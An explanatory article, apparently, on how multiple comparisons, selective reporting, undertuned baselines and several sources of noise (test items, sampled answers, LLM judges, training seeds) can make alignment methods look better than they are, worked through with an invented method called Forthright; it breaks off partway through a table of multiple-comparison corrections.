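# Multiple comparisons and selective reporting in evaluations of alignment methods

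## How can an alignment method look effective when it is not?

An alignment method is a training or inference procedure meant to make an AI model behave as intended, for example more honestly or more safely. Researchers who propose one for a language model usually test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. They compare the scores with those of a baseline, the model or method the new one has to beat, and report a gain if the new scores are higher.

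Some of the gains reported for alignment methods are real, but others come from luck. Two practices that have long worried statisticians make such lucky results more likely to appear in papers. The first is making multiple comparisons, because the more comparisons a researcher makes, the more likely some are to come out well by chance. The second is selective reporting, which means publishing only some of the runs, benchmarks, variants or analyses tried, chosen by their results. Psychology went through a public crisis over both practices in the 2010s, and the tools it uses to address them can be applied to AI research with some changes.

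### An invented paper

Suppose a team proposes Forthright, a method of fine-tuning (further training) a language model to give fewer false answers. Its three variants, A, B and C, use different training examples. The team trains four copies of the same starting model, one with a standard method as the baseline and one with each variant. It then tests all four models on ten benchmarks of 500 items each. The scores are percentages, higher is better, and the best in each row is in bold.

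| Benchmark | Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | 61.4 | 63.0 | **64.8** | 62.2 |
| Admitting ignorance | 54.2 | 53.6 | 55.0 | **56.8** |
| Refusing harmful requests | 88.6 | **90.4** | 89.2 | 87.8 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 71.0 | 72.8 | 70.2 | **74.2** |
| Answering harmless requests | **93.2** | 91.8 | 92.6 | 92.0 |
| Avoiding social bias | 77.4 | 76.8 | **79.0** | 78.2 |
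| Helpfulness | 66.8 | **69.6** | 68.0 | 67.4 |
| Following instructions | 72.6 | 71.4 | **73.8** | 73.0 |
| Mathematics | **58.4** | 57.0 | 58.0 | 56.2 |
| General knowledge | 68.2 | 68.4 | 67.6 | **68.8** |

The obvious claim for the abstract, that Forthright beats the baseline on eight of ten benchmarks by up to 3.4 percentage points, is true.

Training involves chance, for instance in the order in which the model sees its examples. The training seed is the number that fixes this randomness, and a different seed produces a model with somewhat different scores. The team used one seed per row of training, so a higher score in the table could come from a better method or from chance. Helpfulness has no answer key, so the team had a second language model, called an LLM judge, grade the answers. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites evidence that such judges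 have systematic biases, are affected by the position in which an answer appears, and differ from version to version.

The table also has no significance test. Suppose the team ran one on truthfulness, where the baseline got 307 of 500 questions right and variant B got 324. The test would calculate the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the two models were equally truthful. Here it is about 0.27, if one treats the two sets of answers as independent samples. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so the largest gain in the abstract would be far from significant.

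A p-value describes how well the data fit a hypothesis, not how likely the hypothesis is to be true, so 0.27 does not mean there is a 27% chance that Forthright is useless. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn against this misreading in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, written for the American Statistical Association. A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect, since with enough test questions even a trivial gain produces a tiny p-value. A high p-value does not prove that the effect is absent. If researchers run many analyses and report only those that pass the threshold, the reported p-values become "essentially uninterpretable".

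### Four ways the bold numbers can mislead

Noise can make an ineffective method look effective. A model's score would shift if the team trained it again, drew a different 500 questions, or in many cases just ran the same test twice. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of repeating the test by running nine models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed used to generate the answers. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points, and they varied most on the benchmarks with 30 or 40 questions, where one answer is worth about three points. Benchmarks with 500 questions are much steadier, but Forthright's gains are also small, and a gap of two or three points between equally good models is not unusual at that size.

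Three variants on ten benchmarks make thirty comparisons with the baseline. If Forthright had no effect and the team tested each comparison at the 5% level, it should still expect one or two "significant" results (30 × 0.05 = 1.5), about half of them in Forthright's favour. The headline count of eight bold numbers out of ten is even weaker evidence. If the baseline and the three variants were equally good, each would have a one-in-four chance of topping any given benchmark, ignoring ties, so the variants together would take 7.5 of the ten bold numbers on average.

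A method can look more effective than it is when readers see only selected results. No single variant of Forthright beats the baseline by more than 0.6 points on average across the ten benchmarks. The abstract uses the best variant for each benchmark without saying so, which raises the average gain to 1.6 points, although no single model achieved that gain. Readers can check this from the table, but they can't check whether the team also tried a variant D or four more benchmarks and left out the results.

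*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) gives real examples from OpenAI's launch post for its model GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with a prompt that made it reason step by step. The rival models were tested without such a prompt, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% without it. The post also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for a competing model shortly before. Chan suspects, but cannot show, that GPT-4o did worse on the other four.

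An undertuned baseline can make a new method look effective even when luck plays no part. The most important setting in a training method is usually the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. A team that invents a method tends to find settings that suit it, but often runs the baseline with whatever settings an earlier paper used.

The best evidence concerns LoRA, which reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training small add-on matrices and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. LoRA is not itself an alignment method, but many alignment methods can be run with it. Researchers have published dozens of claimed improvements to it. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 such papers and found that 46 presented results under a fixed learning rate. They then searched for good settings for plain LoRA and nine of its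 successors. The best learning rates differed widely, by a factor of ten between LoRA and one popular variant. When each method used its own best learning rate, all ten reached peak performance within 1–2% of each other. On one small model, the best method scored 0.84 points higher than the worst, averaged over three training runs.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows that a method can look better than its baseline when both are tested at a learning rate that suits only the method. At a very low learning rate, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on school mathematics problems, while plain LoRA scored 52.82. LoRA-GA starts training with gradients (the signals that determine how the model's weights change) about a hundred times larger, so it can learn at a rate at which plain LoRA barely learns. At higher learning rates, plain LoRA reached a better best score than most of the variants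 it was compared with.

An eleven-point gap like that would pass a significance test and would very probably reappear on every rerun. More seeds and questions reduce noise, but they don't correct a badly set up baseline. Poor baselines also appear outside language model research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a count by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves a class of physics equations faster than ordinary numerical methods. Of these, 60 understated how well the ordinary methods perform.

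### Why nobody has to cheat

It is tempting to read all this as an accusation. Mostly it isn't one, and the clearest argument why comes from Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*. They set apart four ways to arrive at a test result:

1. There is only one possible test, and the researcher runs it.
2. There are many possible tests, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
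3. The researcher runs a single test, but would have run a different one had the data looked different.
4. The researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken write the third case, which looks honest, as $T(y;\phi(y))$, where the test $T$ on data $y$ depends on choices $\phi$ that themselves depend on $y$. They think researchers usually do this. Critics who point it out seem to be alleging deliberate fishing, as in the fourth case. The researchers know they ran only one analysis, so they deny fishing and conclude that there is no problem.

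One of their examples is a study linking men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. The researchers noted that a key result was not significant in their American sample when they used the full set of survey questions. Two of the questions looked unreliable in that sample, so they dropped them, and the result became significant. Dropping unreliable questions is sensible, but the researchers might not have looked for any if the result had been significant from the start.

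The Forthright team will face the same sort of choice. For example, the LLM judge might return garbled verdicts on thirty answers. The team could defensibly drop those answers, count them as failures or ask the judge again. If dropping them leaves Forthright ahead, the team has little reason to consider the other two options. The psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn named such choices "researcher degrees of freedom". They attribute the resulting errors to ambiguity and the desire for a publishable result, which can produce them without any malice.

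Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to consider analyses a researcher never ran, because a p-value is already a claim about data that never occurred. It gives the share of imaginary repetitions in which luck alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the real one, so it depends on how the researcher would have analyzed the data in those repetitions. Gelman and Loken add that forking paths do little damage when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Forking paths are therefore unlikely to explain a drop in harmful answers from 40% to 2% on a large test set, but they could explain Forthright's gains of two or three points.

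### How psychology found the problem

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) got many psychologists' attention with an absurd result from real data. It reported that 20 students had listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. Those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040), a difference the song could not have caused.

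"False-Positive Psychology" then reported what its first account of the experiment had left out, although that account had met the reporting standards of the day. The researchers had tested 34 students, including a third group that heard a children's song. They had asked twelve questions, including one about the square root of 100. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no plan for when to stop. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment p was 0.33.

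They also simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect and counted how often a flexible researcher would get a significant result at the 5% level. Each of their four freedoms has a rough counterpart in the Forthright paper.

| Freedom | False positives | Counterpart in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, used singly or averaged | 9.5% | Two scoring rules for one benchmark |
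| Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | Extra seeds or test items after a look at the scores |
| Optional adjustment for another variable | 11.7% | Optional adjustment of the judge's grades for answer length |
| Three conditions, with the option to drop one | 12.6% | Leaving out a weak variant |
| All four together | 60.7% | |

The percentages come from small experiments with 20 people per group, so they should not be applied directly to benchmarks. The risk of a false positive still grows in the same way as researchers combine these freedoms. Each freedom looks harmless alone, but a researcher who uses all four is more likely than not to find an effect in pure noise.

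*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) tried to measure how much of the published literature had this problem. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from three leading journals, using the original materials where available and registering their analysis plans in advance. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, compared with 36% of the replications. Given the size of the new samples, about 89 of those 97 findings should have replicated if all of them had been true and accurately measured, but only 35 did. The average effect in the replications was half as large as in the original studies.

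The other 62 findings are not necessarily false, since a replication can miss a real effect, and a new sample or setting can change one. By a less strict measure, 47% of the findings held up, meaning that the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. Still, the replications were free of selection because the group reported every result, and selection in the original studies is the most natural explanation for why effects were generally smaller in the replications.

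Reformers in psychology have promoted three remedies in particular. Corrections for multiple comparisons make each test harder to pass as the number of tests grows. Preregistration is a dated public record of hypotheses, design and analysis that researchers make before they collect data. A specification curve shows the results of all defensible ways of running and analysing a study, sorted by size, with the choices behind each. Simmons and colleagues doubted that corrections could address undisclosed flexibility, because a correction requires a count of the tests and nobody knows how many a researcher might have run. They instead asked researchers to disclose every measure, every condition and the rule for stopping data collection.

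### What is different about machine learning

People use terms inconsistently when discussing a "replication crisis" in AI, so three definitions are useful here. Reproduction means rebuilding a published method and its evaluation to check whether they give the published numbers. Reanalysis means retesting a published claim with corrected statistics or under a shared evaluation setup. Replication, as psychologists use the term, means repeating a study with new data.

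Running the team's code with the same seeds should reproduce Forthright's results table, including any scores that were high by chance. A reanalysis might show that none of the thirty comparisons is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Only new training runs and new questions would test whether Forthright makes models more truthful.

Machine learning researchers often publish their code, which makes their results easier to check. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, praise this habit and the field's shared benchmarks. They also warn that rerunning code checks a result without testing the conclusion drawn from it. They would like teams to redo important findings from the published description alone.

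Testing a method again also takes little time or money. A psychologist who wants another try has to recruit and pay more people, while the Forthright team can change a prompt and have new scores within the hour. The team can use these reruns to measure noise properly, but it can just as easily keep going until the scores look good. Vaccaro argues that ordinary machine learning benchmarks limit the damage because the test set and the metric are fixed, and that experiments on the behaviour of AI agents lack this protection. Alignment evaluations seem to fall somewhere between, since the questions are fixed but the prompt, the judge and the choice of ten benchmarks out of the dozens available are not. Training can be so expensive that a team can afford only one seed per variant, and rerunning the tests then doesn't measure the variation between training runs, which is the noise that matters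 most.

Reusing a fixed test set can also make a method look better than it is. Psychologists replicate studies with new people, but AI researchers reuse the same 500 questions, so any quirk in those questions favours the same methods every time. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers rarely try to collect a fresh sample, and that when they have, the original claims have failed to hold. Reuse also allows selection to happen gradually. Bell and Kampman describe researchers who try various ideas against a benchmark and publish the one that works best, which amounts to choosing the hypothesis after seeing the results.

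The most important practical difference may be that machine learning papers often contain no p-values. In Hullman and colleagues' comparison, psychologists tend to steer, often without noticing, towards statistical significance, and machine learning researchers towards beating the best published score. These researchers often don't report how many models they trained along the way, or the failures among them. A critic can recompute the error rate stated with a p-value of 0.04, even a suspiciously convenient one, but a score of 64.8 in bold has no stated error rate. Before anyone can ask whether a correction would eliminate Forthright's gain, someone has to work out how much the score would have changed by chance.

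## How far can a score move by chance alone?

Chance affects a benchmark score through the questions included in the benchmark, the answers the model samples, the judge's verdicts if there is a judge, and the seed of the training run. The usual error bar, a standard error calculated over the benchmark's items, covers variation from the questions, the answers and the judge's random errors. It doesn't cover variation from the training seed, and adding more items doesn't change that.

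### The questions

The Forthright team's 500 truthfulness questions stand in for all the questions of that kind it could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ unrelated questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE}(p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

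The standard error of a score is the standard deviation the score would have over many samples of the same number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, and such intervals should contain the true score 95% of the time. For a score of 80% on 300 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/300}$, or 2.3 percentage points, so the interval is about ±4.5 points. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

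When two models answer separate sets of questions, the variances add:

$$\mathrm{SE}(p_A-p_B)=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

For Forthright's variant B (64.8%) and the baseline (61.4%), the standard error of the difference is 3.05 points. The gain is therefore 3.4 points, plus or minus 6.0 at 95% confidence, which matches the earlier p-value of 0.27.

That calculation wastes information, because both models answered the same 500 questions. A question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and only the questions on which they disagree can separate them. Let $b$ be the number that only the new model got right and $c$ the number that only the baseline got right. The difference in scores is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

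$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and $z=(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ would fall outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. With only a handful of disagreements, the exact coin-toss probabilities are safer. Variant B is 17 questions ahead, but the published table doesn't show the total number of disagreements, and z depends heavily on that number.

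| Disagreements | Only variant B right | Only baseline right | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 233 (as if unrelated) | 125 | 108 | 0.27 |
| 125 | 71 | 54 | 0.13 |
| 61 | 39 | 22 | 0.03 |

With 61 disagreements, the standard error falls to 1.55 points, half the unpaired figure. A reader can't run this paired test from two percentages, so the team has to publish its results for each question.

### Questions that come in groups

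All of this assumes unrelated questions. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or generate many variants from one template, and a model that misreads the passage will tend to miss all of its questions. Miller's correction, which comes from the social sciences, is the clustered standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}d_i\Big)^2}$$

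Here $d_i$ is the score on question $i$ minus the overall average, and the inner sum adds these deviations within group $g$ before squaring. If a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, the deviations add up and the standard error grows. Otherwise they largely cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. The same formula works for comparing two models if the score on each question is replaced by the difference between the two models' scores. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

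Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more scores vary by chance when test problems share templates. Scores on 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary error bars stayed the same width, so the 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised that to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates vary. A jailbreak benchmark that puts a few harmful requests into many templates could have the same weakness.

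Not every grouping requires a correction, though. When Qiu sorted a mathematics benchmark by subject and difficulty, the ordinary intervals were fine as long as every sample had the same mix of subjects and levels, even though the standard formula seemed to show strong clustering. A safety benchmark with a fixed number of prompts per type of harm therefore doesn't need a correction just because it has categories.

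### Small benchmarks and rates near zero

The ±1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, by which an average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution. Researchers disagree about how many scores are enough. Miller considers the normal formula adequate for large benchmarks and the bootstrap (re-drawing the observed answers thousands of times to see how the score varies) unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many new benchmarks have only tens or hundreds of items. In their simulations with 100 questions, the normal formula's intervals, which should contain the true score 95% of the time, did so 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also performed poorly on small samples.

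The worst case is common in safety testing. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of 50 prompts, the normal formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model's true rate of harmful answers is known to be exactly zero. The bootstrap gives the same result because it has only harmless answers to draw from. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all true rates are equally likely. For 0 out of 50, the upper limit is 7.1% for the Wilson interval and 7.0% for the Bayesian one.

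At 80% on 300 questions, by contrast, the Wilson interval runs from 75.1% to 84.1% and the normal one from 75.5% to 84.5%, so the choice between them hardly matters. It hardly matters for Forthright either. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal formula works on large benchmarks, but see no reason to guess how large a benchmark must be when the alternatives take no extra effort. Their position seems right for a single score.

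Bowyer and colleagues make a more interesting case for Bayesian methods on small benchmarks with paired or grouped questions, where the ready-made alternatives they tried fell short. Their basic simulation setup somewhat favoured the Bayesian intervals, because it drew the true scores from the same distribution those intervals assume. When they changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal intervals.

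A Bayesian analysis also gives the probability that one model is better, which is the number most readers want. For variant B on truthfulness, it would be about 87% if we ignore the pairing. This sounds far more encouraging than p = 0.27, but it comes from the same data and doesn't account for how often new alignment methods turn out to add little.

### The sampled answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Asking the same question twice can therefore produce a right answer and a wrong one. If a team samples $K$ answers to each question and averages them, Miller's breakdown of the variance of the overall score is

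$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $x$ is the model's average score on a question, which varies from question to question, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its answers to question $i$. With one answer per question, the ordinary standard error already contains both parts. Sampling more answers shrinks only the second. In Miller's example, where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

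Repeated sampling may help more when comparing models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analyzed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that in paired comparisons, answer sampling typically contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On a programming benchmark of 164 problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests whose questions have correct answers, so the pattern may not hold for refusals.

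A model may refuse a harmful request on one try and comply on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models of modest size, 20 times each across four temperatures, and had another model label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different labels on different tries. A request counted even if only one of its 20 labels differed, so these percentages greatly overstate how much a model's overall refusal rate moves. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran one safety benchmark five times on the same models and judged that a lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's interpretation.

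Setting the temperature to zero didn't eliminate run-to-run variation in Larsen's experiment, where 5% to 12% of requests still changed label across five runs. Miller advises against this setting because it changes the behaviour under test and can make scores vary more from question to question. If a team reruns a benchmark several times and reports the spread as its error bar, that error bar leaves out the chance variation from the choice of questions, because every rerun uses the same ones.

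### The judge

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same answers. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 general chat prompts twice at temperature zero, with nothing changed between runs. The outcome differed on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because most of the changes cancelled out.

Noise depends heavily on the judge. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times each and found that the share of flipped verdicts ranged from 0.13% to nearly 10%. With the study's main judge, the flips never changed whether a model beat the reference model. Many models next to each other in the ranking still could not be reliably ordered, mainly because the sample of prompts was limited.

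The evidence from safety tests is mixed, but mostly suggests that scores change little when the same outputs are scored again. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, scored identical outputs three times and got nearly the same averages for most models. Larsen looked at requests to which a model had given exactly the same response five times. The judge gave conflicting verdicts on 1 of 643 of these requests for one model and 9 of 154 for another.

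Random grading errors are independent from one item to the next, so the standard error over items includes them and averaging over more items reduces them. A judge's general leniency affects every item, so adding items doesn't remove it. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between judges contributed 0.95 to the variance of a single score for answers from one model, compared with 1.53 for differences between test scenarios. Using the same judge for both models largely cancels its leniency but not its preference for a particular style, and a new training method may well change a model's style.

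### The training seed

Another training seed might have made variant B slightly more truthful on all the questions. Wang explains why the usual error bar doesn't include this. Each sampled answer is a separate draw, so the spread within a benchmark shows how much sampling matters. But a training seed affects all the questions together, so averaging over more questions doesn't remove its effect.

Measuring this noise requires training each method more than once. With $k$ seeds per method and a standard deviation of $s$ between seeds, the standard error of the difference between two methods is $s\sqrt{2/k}$. For three seeds per method and a standard deviation of 2 points, that is 1.63 points. The right multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.776, from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, rather than 1.96, because six runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The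 interval is therefore about ±4.5 points, the same as for a single score of 80% on 300 questions. This assumes that the team measured each model's score without error.

In practice both kinds of noise are present. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a paper on deepfake detection, adds the variances:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=V_{\text{items}}+\frac{s_A^2}{k}+\frac{s_B^2}{k}$$

The table applies this formula to Forthright, using the paired standard error of 1.55 points on 500 questions and assuming a seed standard deviation of 2 points. The entries are approximate standard errors of the gain, in points.

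| Seeds per method | 500 questions | 5,000 questions | Unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

With one seed, using ten times as many questions barely reduces the chance variation in a score. Going from one seed to three on the original 500 questions reduces it more than adding an unlimited number of new questions would. The first row is also hypothetical in a way the others aren't, because a team with one run per method can't estimate the seed standard deviation.

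*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an image-recognition paper, reports an improvement that disappeared when the team trained with new seeds. Adding training examples had lowered the error measure by 0.010, with an interval over test items of 0.001 to 0.020, which excludes zero. The paper concludes that "single-seed significance is not replicability". In another vision paper, *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), the interval over seeds was in one case six times as wide as the interval over images.

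Seed noise on safety benchmarks is sometimes very small. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares two ways of labelling data for safety training, with five seeds for each. The refusal rate on prompts that only look harmful was 5.1 points lower with one than with the other. The seed-by-seed differences had a standard deviation of 0.34 points, which gives an interval of about ±0.4 around that gap, so five seeds were plenty. For *MAPES* (2026), a method for training models on several values at once, standard deviations over three seeds were mostly below one point. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), attack success rates had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points.

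Other results show larger differences between seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a difference of up to 8 points between two seeds in the rate of refusing harmless requests, although that is the largest gap among some 35 comparisons. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned small models on ordinary, harmless data with five seeds and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap comes from answer sampling, since these models ran at a temperature above zero.

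Scores also vary with the pretraining run, not just the seed for safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the safety-training seed explained 19% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked on 150 small models, while the pretraining run explained 32% and the pretraining data 49%.

Occasionally a training run fails outright, and a standard deviation then describes the spread of scores poorly. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports training models to be harmless with an online form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For one small model, general ability fell by 9.6 points on average with a standard deviation of 15.9, because training collapsed on some seeds and not on others. A team that trained only once would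 have seen either little damage to general ability or a severe loss.

Mistakes can also make comparisons across seeds misleading. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a bug made supposedly different DPO runs identical. Noise can be even larger on reasoning tests. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), one of three runs scored more than seven points below the others.

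*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used a single seed for each of 104 combinations of model and training data to save computing time, and it states that its intervals leave out variation between training runs. Using one seed is defensible in a broad survey, but much harder to defend in a paper whose whole claim is that one method beats another by two points.

### Weak tests exaggerate

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Miller gives the number of questions a paired comparison needs:

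$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference and $V$ is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a single question. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the squared term is 7.85. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions.

The same formula also gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference a benchmark can reliably detect. For Forthright's truthfulness test, with 61 disagreements, it is 4.4 points. If the other benchmarks are similar, every gain in the results table is smaller than its benchmark could reliably detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes that papers report the size of a benchmark divided by the size it would need to reliably detect a given gain. For a 3.4-point gain on truthfulness, that ratio is about 0.6.

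Variation between training runs also limits statistical power. With a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the team would need about seven seeds per method for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.4 points, and about 17 for a gain of 2 points, even if each model were measured perfectly.

Low power means that researchers miss real improvements. In *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how sensitive LLM judges are to the wording of their instructions, 13 of 20 comparisons on one task had too little power to detect an effect as large as the one measured. A small estimate from such a comparison is poor evidence that the effect is small.

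A less obvious problem with a weak test is that its significant results exaggerate the effect. Suppose variant B truly improves truthfulness by 2 points and the team uses the unpaired test, with its standard error of 3.05. A gain has to reach 6.0 points to be significant. The test will give a significant result only about 10% of the time, and the estimate will then be at least three times the size of the true effect. Significant estimates will average 7.4 points in size, and about 4% of them will wrongly show variant B doing worse than the baseline.

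Pairing reduces the standard error to 1.55, which raises power to 25% and lowers the average significant estimate to 4.0 points, still double the true gain. The average is too high because only overestimates are large enough to reach significance. If journals and readers pay attention mainly to significant gains, the published size of an improvement will be too large even when the improvement is real and the team did nothing wrong. Another team that plans a follow-up around the 7.4-point estimate will train far too few models to detect the actual 2-point gain.

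## What changes when a method is tested on many benchmarks?

Even if Forthright had no effect, the team's thirty comparisons with the baseline would produce one or two false positives on average. Statisticians usually start from the probability of getting at least one.

### The family-wise error rate

A family of tests is the set of comparisons that together support one claim, and its family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among them. Suppose the method has no effect and each of $m$ independent tests has a probability $\alpha$ of giving a false positive. One test avoids a false positive with probability $1-\alpha$, and all of them do so with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. The family-wise error rate is therefore

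$$\mathrm{FWER}=1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

If Forthright performs no differently from the baseline, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 40% for ten independent tests and 79% for thirty. Half of the false positives would make Forthright look worse than the baseline, but with thirty tests the chance of at least one in its favour is still 53%.

Tests in one paper are rarely independent. When they are positively correlated, false positives tend to occur together, so a paper is more likely to have none. The table gives the family-wise error rate when every pair of tests has the same correlation and the test statistics follow a normal distribution.

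| Correlation between tests | 10 tests | 30 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 17% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

A shared baseline is one source of correlation. If the baseline scores low on a benchmark by chance, all three variants look better there. When the noise in each model's score is independent and equally large, two comparisons with the same baseline have a correlation of 0.5. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations, versus the 26% the formula gives for independent tests.

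Benchmarks can also be correlated, meaning that models that score high on one tend to score high on another. *BenchScope* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.96 between two benchmarks on a public leaderboard, and estimated that the leaderboard's six benchmarks provide only about 1.7 independent signals. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between benchmarks in two earlier studies. These figures mostly reflect real differences in ability between models, so they should not be put into the table above. When two models are equally good, one can still score higher by luck on one benchmark and lower on another. The figures do suggest that a real improvement on one benchmark will often appear on its near-duplicate too, so reporting both wins adds little evidence.

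### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest:

1. Count the tests, $m$.
2. Divide the significance level by that number.
3. Declare a result significant if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$.

If each of $m$ tests uses a threshold of $\alpha/m$, the probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is $m\times\alpha/m=\alpha$. This holds no matter how the tests are correlated.

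Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant results:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, then $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit, and declare only the earlier ones significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls a different quantity, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant:

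1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with $k\alpha/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ that passes, and declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant, even any that missed their own limits.

The original procedure assumes independent tests, though statisticians have extended it to some forms of dependence.

Suppose another team tests one method on ten benchmarks. The invented p-values below are one-sided, so a small value is evidence that the method beats the baseline, and a value above 0.5 means the method scored below the baseline.

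| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
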